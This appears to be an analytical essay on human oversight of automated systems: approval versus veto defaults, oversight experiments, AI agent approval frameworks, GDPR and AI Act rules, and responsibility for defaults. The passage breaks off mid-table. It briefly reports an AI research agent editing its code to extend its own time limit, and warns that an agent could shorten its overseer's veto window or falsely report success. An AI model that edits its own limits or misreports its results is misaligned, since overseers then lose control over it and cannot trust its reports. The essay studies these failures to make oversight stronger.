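Bombers are a clear case of a designer choosing between two kinds of failure. In the late 1950s the US Strategic Air Command adopted a procedure known as "fail-safe" and later as "positive control". When a warning came, its bombers could take off and fly towards a fixed point outside enemy territory, but had to turn back there unless they received a coded order to go on. They would therefore return if a radio broke, a frequency was jammed or the commanders were killed before the order reached them.

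Because the bombers would turn back unless ordered to attack, the Air Force could launch them on an ambiguous warning. But an enemy who cut its communications might also prevent its retaliation. If the bombers instead attacked unless recalled, that enemy would gain nothing, but a faulty radio could start a war. There is no such choice with a ballistic missile after launch, since it can't turn round and land.

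| | Who may act | Time to act | What silence leads to | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, version A | The clerk | No limit | No payment | Yes, she can approve later |
| Invoice, version B | The clerk | 30 minutes | Payment | Only if the supplier cooperates |
| Loan request | The loan officer | 10 days | Refusal | The applicant can apply again |
| Train in Germany | The driver | About 35 seconds | Braking | Yes, the train can start again |
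| Car under UN Regulation No. 157 | The driver | Normally at least 10 seconds | A controlled stop | Yes, unless another car hits it |
| Bomber | The commanders | Until the turning point | Return to base | Yes, it can take off again |

When nobody answers, the train, the car and the bomber give up some progress to keep as many options as possible open for later. Version B gives up later options to keep making progress. That can be sensible for invoices, as the calculation showed, because most of them are correct and delays add up.

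### Experiments with drone operators and pilots

Automation researchers call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". Mitchell and colleagues summarise several experiments in which Ruff and colleagues compared the two. In one, each participant supervised one, two or four simulated drones by manual control, by consent or by exception. Participants performed best and were most aware of the situation under management by consent, although they didn't always rate their workload as lower.

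A later experiment with two or four drones found no significant difference between consent and exception, probably because participants under exception usually carried out the computer's announced action themselves before the time ran out. In a follow-up with four drones, the experimenters varied the time allowed for a veto. The two rules still didn't differ in performance, but shorter limits increased the workload and made performance worse.

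Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the participants either weren't evaluating the computer's recommendations properly or didn't trust it. A simpler lesson is that an experiment in which nearly everybody answers in time will find little difference between approval and veto, because the two lead to different outcomes only when somebody doesn't answer. The difference could still be large when many people fail to answer.

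Mitchell and colleagues ran an experiment in which one operator supervised four armed drones in a simulated mission of about half an hour. The drones had to destroy a list of targets, each within its own time window. The experiment compared levels 1, 2, 4 and 6, with either few or many changes to the plan during the mission. By default, if a drone reached a target and the operator did nothing, it circled there and missed the target if the window closed. At level 6, the computer went ahead unless the operator vetoed it.

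Level 6 performed best on several measures, but drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. Similarly, in the payment example, the veto system has fewer delays but more wrong actions. The experiment didn't include level 5, so we can't tell from it whether asking for approval would have prevented the drones' mistakes without unacceptable drawbacks.

The worst results came at level 4, where the computer only made suggestions. Its display predicted busy periods, and operators responded by trying to perfect the schedule of all four drones at once instead of dealing with the next few minutes. Evidently, how a system presents a choice can matter as much as what it does when nobody answers.

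An operator who answers promptly may still approve an action without noticing a problem. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict: either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the automated flight systems carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation proceed. They did particularly badly when the problem was in how the automation carried out the instruction. A rule for what the system does when nobody answers cannot prevent these errors, because the operator has answered.

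A veto is hard to time. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, presented controllers, pilots and dispatchers with a planned air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would manage the exceptions. A controller who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but after waiting for better evidence may have too little time left to fix the problem. Requiring approval avoids this difficulty because the machine waits for the person to decide.

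Baum and Laux add that a person on the loop has to stay vigilant without being involved in the work. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation often leaves people with a harder job and less practice at it. If a company tries to save its clerk time by having her veto decisions instead of approving each one, she may need more concentration for the few objections that remain.

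### Choosing the time limit

A time limit is useful only if a person can answer within it. Mitchell and colleagues divide a machine's waiting time into three parts: the time before the operator notices that it needs attention, the time it waits behind other tasks, and the time the operator takes to deal with it. In their drone experiment, most of the waiting happened because operators failed to notice that a drone needed attention.

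Suppose 20 invoices reach the clerk in version B at nine o'clock, and she needs two minutes to check each one. By half past nine she has checked 15, and the software pays the other five unread. If she doesn't notice the invoices until ten past nine, she checks only ten. A louder alert would help her start sooner, but a faster computer would make no difference.

A formula that Mitchell and colleagues discuss estimates how many machines one person can supervise:

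N = T ÷ I + 1,

where T is how long a machine can run before it needs attention and I is how long the person spends on it each time. If a robot can run for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can look after six. Mitchell and colleagues add the time a robot waits in the queue or goes unnoticed to I. With three minutes of such waiting, the number falls to 10 ÷ 5 + 1 = 3. A manager who uses only the first version of the formula may give an operator twice as many robots as she can handle.

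Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, turn the question into a probability that a company can estimate from its records. They are concerned with AI agents that defend computer networks, for example by cutting off an infected machine. For each mode of operation and each moment, they define

P = the probability that a qualified person overrides the agent within the time limit.

One proposed default test requires 95 per cent of overrides to arrive within the limit. To apply this to version B, the company could send the clerk test invoices with obvious errors at different times of the day. If it takes 50 minutes for 95 per cent of her objections to arrive, a limit of 30 minutes is too short. The company should test Friday evenings separately, since an average over the week could hide an hour when nobody is there.

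Kang and colleagues also make an agent's authority depend on whether someone can undo its actions. In the most cautious mode, the agent only proposes actions and a human must approve them. In the next, it may act alone if the organisation can reverse the action within a set time. High-impact actions need authorisation in advance and a review afterwards. A final mode halts the agent. If a rehearsal shows that reversing an action fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until it passes a new test. An operator must have at least two independent ways to halt the agent, in case one fails.

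The scheme is illustrated with invented scenarios rather than measurements of a working system. In one, an agent detects many files being renamed, mistakes an approved data transfer for an attack and isolates a server. This interrupts a service that customers are using. Disconnecting a system is often the cautious choice, but here it causes the harm, so the agent's designers can't assume that stopping is always safe.

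Network defence also has opponents, who can exploit a time limit. In version B, a fraudster can get a forged invoice paid by keeping the clerk busy for half an hour, perhaps with 50 harmless invoices sent first. In version A, the same trick delays the payments but doesn't release the money.

### Software agents that wait for permission

AI agents often ask their users for permission before they act, so the question of what to do when nobody answers comes up many times a day. Programmers usually take an agent's approval step from a ready-made framework, and frameworks differ in what they do when the user doesn't answer.

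Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes a component that pauses an agent before it uses a tool, such as a program that deletes files. The agent goes ahead if the tool is on an approved list or the user has already marked it as trusted. Otherwise the component asks the user and cancels the action if the user says no. The published flow chart shows what happens after a yes or a no, but not what happens if the user doesn't answer.

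In an example from Temporal, a platform for long-running programs, an agent waits for human approval before taking a risky action, and the program cancels the action if the user rejects it or the time runs out. The wait can last hours, days or indefinitely, and interrupting the program does not reset the timer. The timeout setting therefore determines whether an unanswered request stays open, as in version A, or is cancelled.

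Todoist's *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes an automation in a consumer to-do list app. Before cleaning up inactive projects, the automation pauses and offers the user three options: archive, delete or do nothing. It takes no further action until the user answers. Choosing "do nothing" therefore differs from not answering, because the automation can then move on to its next step.

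Cheng and Cheng propose an approval service with four design dimensions: when the agent must ask, who answers, what kind of answer it needs and which channel carries the question. They do not include how long the agent waits or what happens if nobody answers. In one mode the agent keeps checking until the request is complete, so if it asks on Friday evening and the manager is away, it could still be checking on Monday.

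Waiting can cause harm because circumstances may change before the user answers. Suppose an agent asks on Friday whether to book a flight for €90, and the user approves on Monday, when the fare is €240. She agreed to pay €90, so the agent doesn't have her approval to book at the new price. The request should expire once its details are out of date, or the agent should check the price again before booking and ask her again if it has changed.

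Asking too often also defeats the purpose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving requests stop paying close attention to them. It also reports that experienced developers tend to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because these users always answer, a framework that records only yes, no and time-out would not detect the problem. They are like the clerk in the payment example who looks at everything and catches a fifth of the errors.

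Some developers set up coding agents to work largely without asking for human input. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, examined 50 publicly available "loops", reusable instructions that let an agent work towards a goal without a person prompting each step. The main check on the result is an automatic test or fixed rule in 35 of the loops, an AI model's judgement in 11, and a human checkpoint in one. Because these loops were designed to run without step-by-step prompts, the figures don't show how often users in general approve or interrupt their agents.

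Of the 50 loops in Macedo's study, 37 have named end states. Macedo recommends separate names for success, having nothing to do, being blocked, making no progress and running out of budget. An agent that has used up its budget must never report success. "Nobody answered" should also have its own name, because a user who finds a task marked "complete" will not think to look for the request she missed.

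A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it, as Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They also recall a failure of the AI Scientist, a research agent that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. During testing, the company limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster.

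A time limit for objections is just as vulnerable if the agent can change it. An agent that runs the payments in version B and can change its own settings could cut the clerk's half hour to one second, and she would still see an "object" button on her screen. The timer and the rule for what happens when nobody answers therefore belong in a part of the system that the agent can't edit.

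## How the law on human oversight treats the default path

Laws on human oversight rarely mention a default path, but many of them limit what a system may do when nobody responds. European law, for example, restricts significant decisions about people made without human involvement. A bank that uses software to refuse loans therefore has less freedom to choose its default than a company that uses software to pay invoices, which can mostly decide what happens when nobody answers. To find the limit in a particular law, we can ask what the system may still do if no human acts.

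### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

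If no exception applies and no human is involved, the system may not take the decision at all. If the applicant has consented, the system may decide alone, and a human has to review her case only if she asks. If she misses the letter and so doesn't ask, the software's decision stands.

In the earlier example, a bank officer refused 300 loan requests in a month, and the bank's software refused another 100 that he hadn't answered in time. Article 22 concerns individual decisions, so two refusals from the same process can have different legal statuses. The 100 automatic refusals appear to fall under the article, because no human took part in them. Whether the other 300 do depends on what the officer did before he signed them.

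In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA for details, and it replied that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court reasoned that if scoring didn't count as a decision, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because a lender can't explain a score that somebody else calculated. The court also treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if the applicant never invokes it. If it were only a right that applicants had to claim, an automated refusal would be lawful until someone objected.

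The ruling depends on what lenders usually do, which the default path doesn't show. Suppose two banks require an officer's signature for every loan and every refusal, so the officers at both are in the loop. Officers at the first bank refuse 99 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while those at the second refuse 60. The score is much more likely to count as a decision at the first bank. Baum and Laux accept that their causal analysis can help frame this legal question but can't settle it.

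The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives similar practical advice, though not as legal interpretation. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) suggests a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it operated alone and arrange oversight accordingly.

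The European Commission has proposed a new version of Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that it would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed a position in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can't begin until the Parliament has its own position. The existing wording applies until those talks finish.

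The UK has already replaced its version of the article. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. An officer who signs whatever the software suggests would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

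However, failing the test now has milder consequences in the UK. The act allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation informs the people affected and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender's software may therefore keep refusing loans without anyone intervening in many cases where EU law would allow this only under an exception.

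### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a separate rule on human oversight for high-risk systems, which include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. It does not apply yet, because an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it and the other requirements for such systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the original date as 2 August 2026 and includes biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services among the sensitive fields.

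The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. It also lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. The wording of Article 14 appears unchanged, since the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no amendment to it.

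Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

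Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to intervene in its operation or stop it.

The three verbs in the clause on outputs, "disregard", "override" and "reverse", suit different default paths. An officer can disregard a recommendation that has no effect until he acts on it. He can override a refusal that the software is about to send, and reverse one that it has already sent. The clause therefore allows a bank to choose approval, a veto or later correction, as long as its choice matches the risks. Later correction would be a poor choice if applicants lose the houses they want to buy before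 anyone reviews the refusals.

The clause on stopping requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". It doesn't require the system to reach that state if nobody presses the button. The designer also has to work out which state is safe, since halting may not be safe. For software that pays unemployment benefits, the safe state might be to keep paying last month's amounts until someone has found the fault.

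The first four paragraphs thus contain no explicit rule for what happens when an overseer doesn't respond. Paragraph 3 may still rule out some designs. If software cancels a disabled person's home care unless an official objects within a minute, a regulator could reasonably argue that this oversight doesn't match the risk.

Paragraph 5 is much stricter. It concerns remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may take no action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose cameras at a stadium match a visitor to a list of banned fans. Let V₁ and V₂ be 1 if the first and second checker confirm the match and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the stadium acts on it. The rule is

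A ≤ V₁ × V₂.

The sign is "≤" because two confirmations permit the stadium to act but don't oblige it to. If either checker doesn't respond, the right-hand side is 0 and the stadium may not act, so here the law sets the default.

Paragraph 5 also requires the checkers to verify a match "separately", which affects how many false matches they both confirm. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 4 per cent. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, both confirm 20 per cent. The EDPS distinguishes checks in sequence from checks in parallel, where neither person knows the other's answer, and notes that parallel checks reduce the influence of the first judgement. Parallel checks also seem closer to the wording of paragraph 5.

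The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate there under EU or national law. Other laws and the design of the system then determine what happens to a match that nobody has checked.

### Weapons that wait and weapons that don't

Baum and Laux note that the terms human "in" and "on" the loop have a long history in the debate about autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, makes a similar distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", so an operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

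If the operator falls asleep before selecting anything, a semi-autonomous weapon should engage nothing, while an operator-supervised one that is already active may keep firing. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator of the first weapon is in the loop for the choice of target, and the operator of the second is on the loop. The categories don't show whether anyone can stop a weapon after launch. A missile that homes in on a target its operator selected can count as semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back.

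The directive also covers cases where an operator cannot intervene because contact has been lost. A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not then select and engage new targets by itself. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can both be lawful, and both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders room to decide what is appropriate.

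### The overseer and the necessary link

Neither Article 14 nor the US directive defines an overseer in causal terms. Baum and Laux do so in their Definition 3, which in simpler words is:

A person is a human overseer of a decision process if and only if they are systematically prepared to watch the process consciously and intervene when necessary, and are in a position to do both, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. Meeting these conditions is also what makes the person an overseer.

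From this they derive a lemma, or intermediate result, that a human overseer is always on the loop. As an overseer, she can intervene without taking part in every decision, and the default chain can run without her. The same person may also approve individual decisions, but in a separate role.

Definition 3 doesn't mention the loop, so the lemma follows only if "intervening" already means acting from outside the process. Baum and Laux treat this as part of what oversight means. Someone who regards approval as one form of oversight would reject both that premise and the lemma.

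Baum and Laux use the distinction to argue that Article 14 can protect people better than Article 22. Article 22 is naturally read as requiring a human in the loop, but on its wording a person who approves everything without thinking may be enough. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so the overseer must be ready and able to intervene. Suppose an officer at one bank must sign 500 loan decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than a minute for each. At another bank, the software sends its decisions after a day unless a trained overseer objects, and the overseer spends eight hours on the 40 most doubtful cases, or 12 minutes on each. Applicants may well be better protected at the second bank.

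This compares a good application of one article with a poor application of the other. In their guidelines, the European data protection authorities already reject token gestures under Article 22 and expect a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In SCHUFA, the court likewise considered more than who signed the decision. Baum and Laux limit their claim to the wording of Article 22 and to well-implemented oversight, and within those limits it is plausible.

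Article 14 helps most when the overseer is present and alert, and Article 22 when she is absent. If she is ill for a week, the second bank's software keeps refusing people, whereas the first bank sends nothing until somebody signs. A bank in the EU will have to comply with both articles from December 2027 if its credit software is high-risk and its decisions fall under Article 22.

### Does the two-person rule refute the lemma?

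The two-person rule looks like a counterexample to the lemma. It appears in an article headed "Human oversight", and paragraph 5 requires the oversight measures to ensure it. Yet the stadium can't lawfully act on a match until two people approve it. If only two employees have the training, each is in the loop under Definition 1. If any two of five can approve a match, no single employee is necessary, but the group still is. The EDPS also says that oversight may require an operator to approve or reject outputs.

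The best reply is to separate the matching from the stadium's response to a match. The cameras and software produce a match without the checkers, who can then discard it, so the checkers are on the loop for the matching and in the loop only for the response. Paragraph 5 supports this division because it distinguishes the identification from the action based on it. Similarly, the judge in Baum and Laux's example is in the loop for the sentence but not for the risk score.

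This reply has drawbacks. Baum and Laux hold that a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop because the output can't take effect without it, and a match that nobody may act on has hardly taken effect. Almost any process can also be divided in the same way. The clerk in version A, who must approve every payment, could be on the loop for the drafting of payment orders. With suitable preparation, nearly anyone who approves things would then oversee the step before her own. The lemma would still be true, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether an approval step counts as oversight.

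Another reply relies on the words "in addition" in paragraph 5, which suggest that the two confirmations supplement ordinary oversight, but the article's heading suggests the opposite. Baum and Laux say they don't aim to explain the AI Act's own terms, so the Act's usage can't refute their definition. For the same reason, a lawyer can't rely on the lemma to interpret the Act.

The lemma is more useful to the stadium's managers. Two people who check one identification at a time may never notice that the cameras misidentify women three times as often as men. Somebody has to review many identifications together and be able to switch the system off, and appointing two checkers doesn't fill that role.

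### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can have the right position in a process and still be unable to prevent anything. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for an overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The EDPS adopts these with small changes and describes cases of failed oversight, several of which match specific conditions.

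Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under Definition 2, an adviser with a working override button is on the loop even if her manager forbids her to use it, although she can then do little to help the unemployed person.

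Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. They could see the images and were free to disagree with the system, but its suggestions influenced how they interpreted the images.

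An overseer has self-control if she can choose any available action and carry it out. She can lose it through exhaustion, or because the job is so dull that a normal person's attention wanders. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. The investigators also criticised how Uber made sure that its drivers paid attention.

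Finally, the overseer must want to reduce the risks. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

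Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with Article 14 shortly before the AI Act became law. The clauses on overriding and stopping the system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the clauses on understanding the system and its output correspond to epistemic access. Little in the text corresponds directly to intentions. Article 14(4) also leaves out the system's input, although an officer who can't see the input is unlikely to notice that the software has read an income of €3,000 as €300.

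None of the four conditions depends on whether the person is in the loop or on the loop. An official who must sign every debt notice can fail all four, and so can an official whose only power is to stop a notice.

### Testing a system with nobody at the desk

Rather than only imagine what the system would do with no one overseeing it, an inspector could run a copy on past cases without an overseer and compare the results with what the law allows.

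| Rule | What may the system do with nobody there? |
|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR, no exception | Take no decision that significantly affects a person |
| Article 22 GDPR, with consent | Decide, with human review if the person asks |
| UK act, most personal data | Decide, with human review if the person asks |
| Article 14, paragraphs 1 to 4 | Follow its design, if the oversight still matches the risks |
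| Article 14, paragraph 5 | Produce matches on which nobody may act |
| US directive, semi-autonomous weapon | Engage only targets an operator has already selected |
| US directive, operator-supervised weapon | Select and engage targets once activated |

The inspector should test several kinds of absence, because software may treat them differently. The overseer may never log in, open a case but leave it unanswered, or never receive the alert. To test the two-person rule, the inspector should have one checker confirm a match while the other stays away, and should also check whether one employee with two accounts can supply both confirmations.

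An absence test shows what the system does without the overseer, but not whether she is any good. For that, the inspector has to bring her back and add some errors. Suppose two banks each process 1,000 test cases, of which 50 contain a serious mistake:

| Mistakes that get through, out of 50 | Overseer absent | Overseer present |
|---|---|---|
| Bank that requires approval | 0 | 45 |
| Bank that allows a veto | 50 | 15 |

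When no one is at the desk, the bank that requires approval looks perfect because it sends nothing out. On an ordinary day, its officer stops only 5 of the 50 mistakes, while the overseer at the other bank stops 35. An inspector who tested only one of these conditions would get a misleading picture of both banks.

The EDPS describes how airport security already uses planted errors. Threat Image Projection inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS also recommends auditing how much operators rely on a system's output. One method is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the system's output.

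Agreement rates alone are hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. Suppose a similar system makes 1,000 assessments and gets 50 wrong. Officers who correct exactly those 50 agree with it 95 per cent of the time, and so do officers who accept all 50 errors and change 50 correct assessments. To tell the two groups apart, an auditor has to know which assessments were wrong.

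Even a complete set of results does not settle how many mistakes an overseer must stop. The overseer at the bank with the veto stops 70 per cent of the planted mistakes, but Article 14 gives no figure for "effectively", and Baum and Laux give none for "substantially", because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough. Technical standards may eventually supply one for particular kinds of system. Sterz and colleagues point out that following such a standard only creates a presumption that the provider has complied. In a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether 70 per cent was enough.

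## Responsibility for what happens by default

An automated system can do harm that nobody chose at the time. In version B of the invoice software, for example, the company pays a forged invoice because the clerk didn't object within 30 minutes. The forger is the main culprit, but if he has disappeared with the money, the company could blame the clerk, the manager who chose version B or the vendor who set the waiting time. Baum and Laux describe people's causal roles without adopting a theory of moral responsibility, so knowing that the clerk is on the loop doesn't settle who is to blame.

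### Failing to stop a payment and sending one

The clerk could say that she only failed to stop the payment, which is less serious than making it. Her defence has four premises:

1. The process that led to the harm was already under way, and she didn't start it.
2. By staying silent, she allowed the harm but didn't do it.
3. The duty not to do harm is stricter than the duty to prevent it.
4. Other things being equal, a person who breaks a less strict duty is less responsible.

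Premise 1 is true in version B, where the software pays without her, but it would not help her in version A, where she releases each payment herself.

Premise 2 relies on the philosopher Philippa Foot's distinction between starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping it going, and allowing one already under way to continue. Foot also counted removing an obstacle as a way of allowing. If a technician switches off the company's duplicate checker and the software then pays an invoice twice, he has allowed the second payment by acting. Allowing harm is therefore not always the same as doing nothing.

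An example from Foot supports premise 3. A rescuer is driving to save five people from the tide. He may leave one person to drown elsewhere if he can't reach everyone, but he may not drive over someone trapped on the road to get to the five. One person dies and five live in both cases. The example is convincing when the people involved are strangers, but a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't push her in. The clerk's job is to object to bad invoices, so her duty is more like the lifeguard's.

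Premise 4 applies only if other things are equal, including motives. Suppose a forger bribes two clerks with €500 each. One approves his invoice in version A, and the other recognises it in version B and lets the half hour run out. The second clerk does not seem much less responsible. The philosopher James Rachels used a similar pair of cases in 1975 to argue that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Others reply that the bad motive in both cases hides a real but smaller moral difference. Even if they are right, the defence helps a bystander far more than it helps an overseer.

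In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act breaks the chain of causation leading back to the first person. Suppose a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and somebody else deliberately pours petrol on them, the second person caused it.

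The clerk's silence rarely breaks the causal chain. If she is away or hasn't noticed the forgery, her silence is not a deliberate and informed choice, so we can trace the payment back past her to the company's rule and the forger. If she recognises the forgery and lets it through, she is more like someone who watches a fire than someone who pours petrol on it. She then shares responsibility with the others but doesn't relieve them of it.

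An English case from 1948 suggests that the company is still responsible even though the forger acted deliberately after it had chosen version B. A decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left the house he was working in unlocked, and a thief got in. The court held the decorator liable because theft was what a locked door should have prevented. The clerk's veto is likewise meant partly to stop forged invoices, so the forger's crime doesn't excuse a company that made the veto useless.

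### Without the duty, the time or the information

Suppose the clerk had a duty to check invoices and enough time to do it. Her screen showed that the supplier's bank details had changed the day before, but she let the invoice through without looking. She is clearly responsible for the payment, though less so than if she had recognised the forgery.

Suppose the person at the screen is a colleague from marketing who has no such duty, but can see the queue and happens to have an "object" button. If he notices an obvious forgery, he should click the button, because he loses nothing by doing so. But the company can't blame him for not looking.

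A clerk may also lack time, like the one who received 20 invoices at once and could check only 15. If the eighteenth was forged, she is not responsible for missing it, provided she started promptly and had no reason to check it sooner. If too many invoices arrive every Monday and she never tells anyone, she bears some responsibility for the next forgery she misses.

A person who has a duty to act, and tries to, may still lack the information they need. Chiodo and colleagues describe the fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris in April 2019. The alarm system sent the monitoring office a message that didn't specify where the fire was. The employee on duty, on his third day in the job, sent a guard to look, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, because of the risk of false callouts. Somebody had to confirm the fire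 and then phone, and the call came more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on the employee.

These excuses fail if the person created them. A clerk who muted her alerts to watch football can't complain that nobody alerted her.

In each version of the invoice example, the company would not have paid if the person at the screen had objected. Under Hitchcock's test, that person's silence is also a parasitic condition of the payment in every version. Causal analysis can therefore show who was able to stop a payment, but not what the company could reasonably expect of them.

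### The designer of the default

If the clerk didn't have enough time, the company should ask who gave her 30 minutes. Choosing a default is an act, even though the default takes effect when nobody acts. The designer makes the choice in advance, with time to think, and it applies to every invoice. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments, 40 wrong payments went out under the veto rule without anyone looking at them. With the same figures, the manager who chose that rule could have predicted how many payments would be wrong, though not which ones.

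Designers can also often prevent harm more cheaply than overseers. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the Learned Hand formula, an American test named after a judge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance each year that a forged invoice will cost the company €20,000, so P × L is €6,000. Programming the software to hold every invoice with new bank details would cost €1,000 a year, while a second clerk to read everything would cost €40,000. By this formula, the company is negligent if it doesn't add the hold, but it can do without the second clerk.

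Htin wants the law to put duties on both the developer and the deployer. A deployer would be negligent if it gave someone an oversight role without both designing the job around human abilities and training that person to handle failures. If an AI system did harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard. The standard would need to cover what the system does when nobody responds, because otherwise a developer could follow it and still release a system with a dangerous default.

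The designer is less responsible if the deployer can change the setting. Suppose the vendor supplies version B with a 30-minute wait and the company shortens it to two minutes. By Hart and Honoré's criterion, this informed and deliberate change breaks the causal chain to the vendor, so the company is responsible for any forgery that the clerk would have caught in 30 minutes.

If the company leaves the setting alone, then like the clerk, it has failed to change something already in place. Whether that excuses it again depends on duty, time and information. The company has a duty to choose a suitable setting because it decides how to use the software. If the manual explains the wait clearly, the company also has the information. But if the vendor hid the setting, or if 30 minutes is too short for almost any office, the vendor remains responsible, since it could expect many customers to keep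 the preset value. Baum and Laux hold providers responsible for design and updates for as long as a system operates, so a vendor that later learns of the problem should fix it.

### Experiments on blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) studied how people divide blame between humans and machines. Participants read short stories in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. The main driver controls the car, and the second driver monitors and corrects errors. Either driver can be a human or a machine. In a missed intervention, the main driver stays on a course that leads to a pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve. In a mistaken intervention, the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into a pedestrian.

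The first study had 786 participants from the US, whom the researchers recruited online. Each read about one type of car and rated, on a 100-point scale, how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, give these averages:

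| Main driver / second driver | Missed: main | Missed: second | Mistaken: main | Mistaken: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human / human | 74 | 74 | 21 | 84 |
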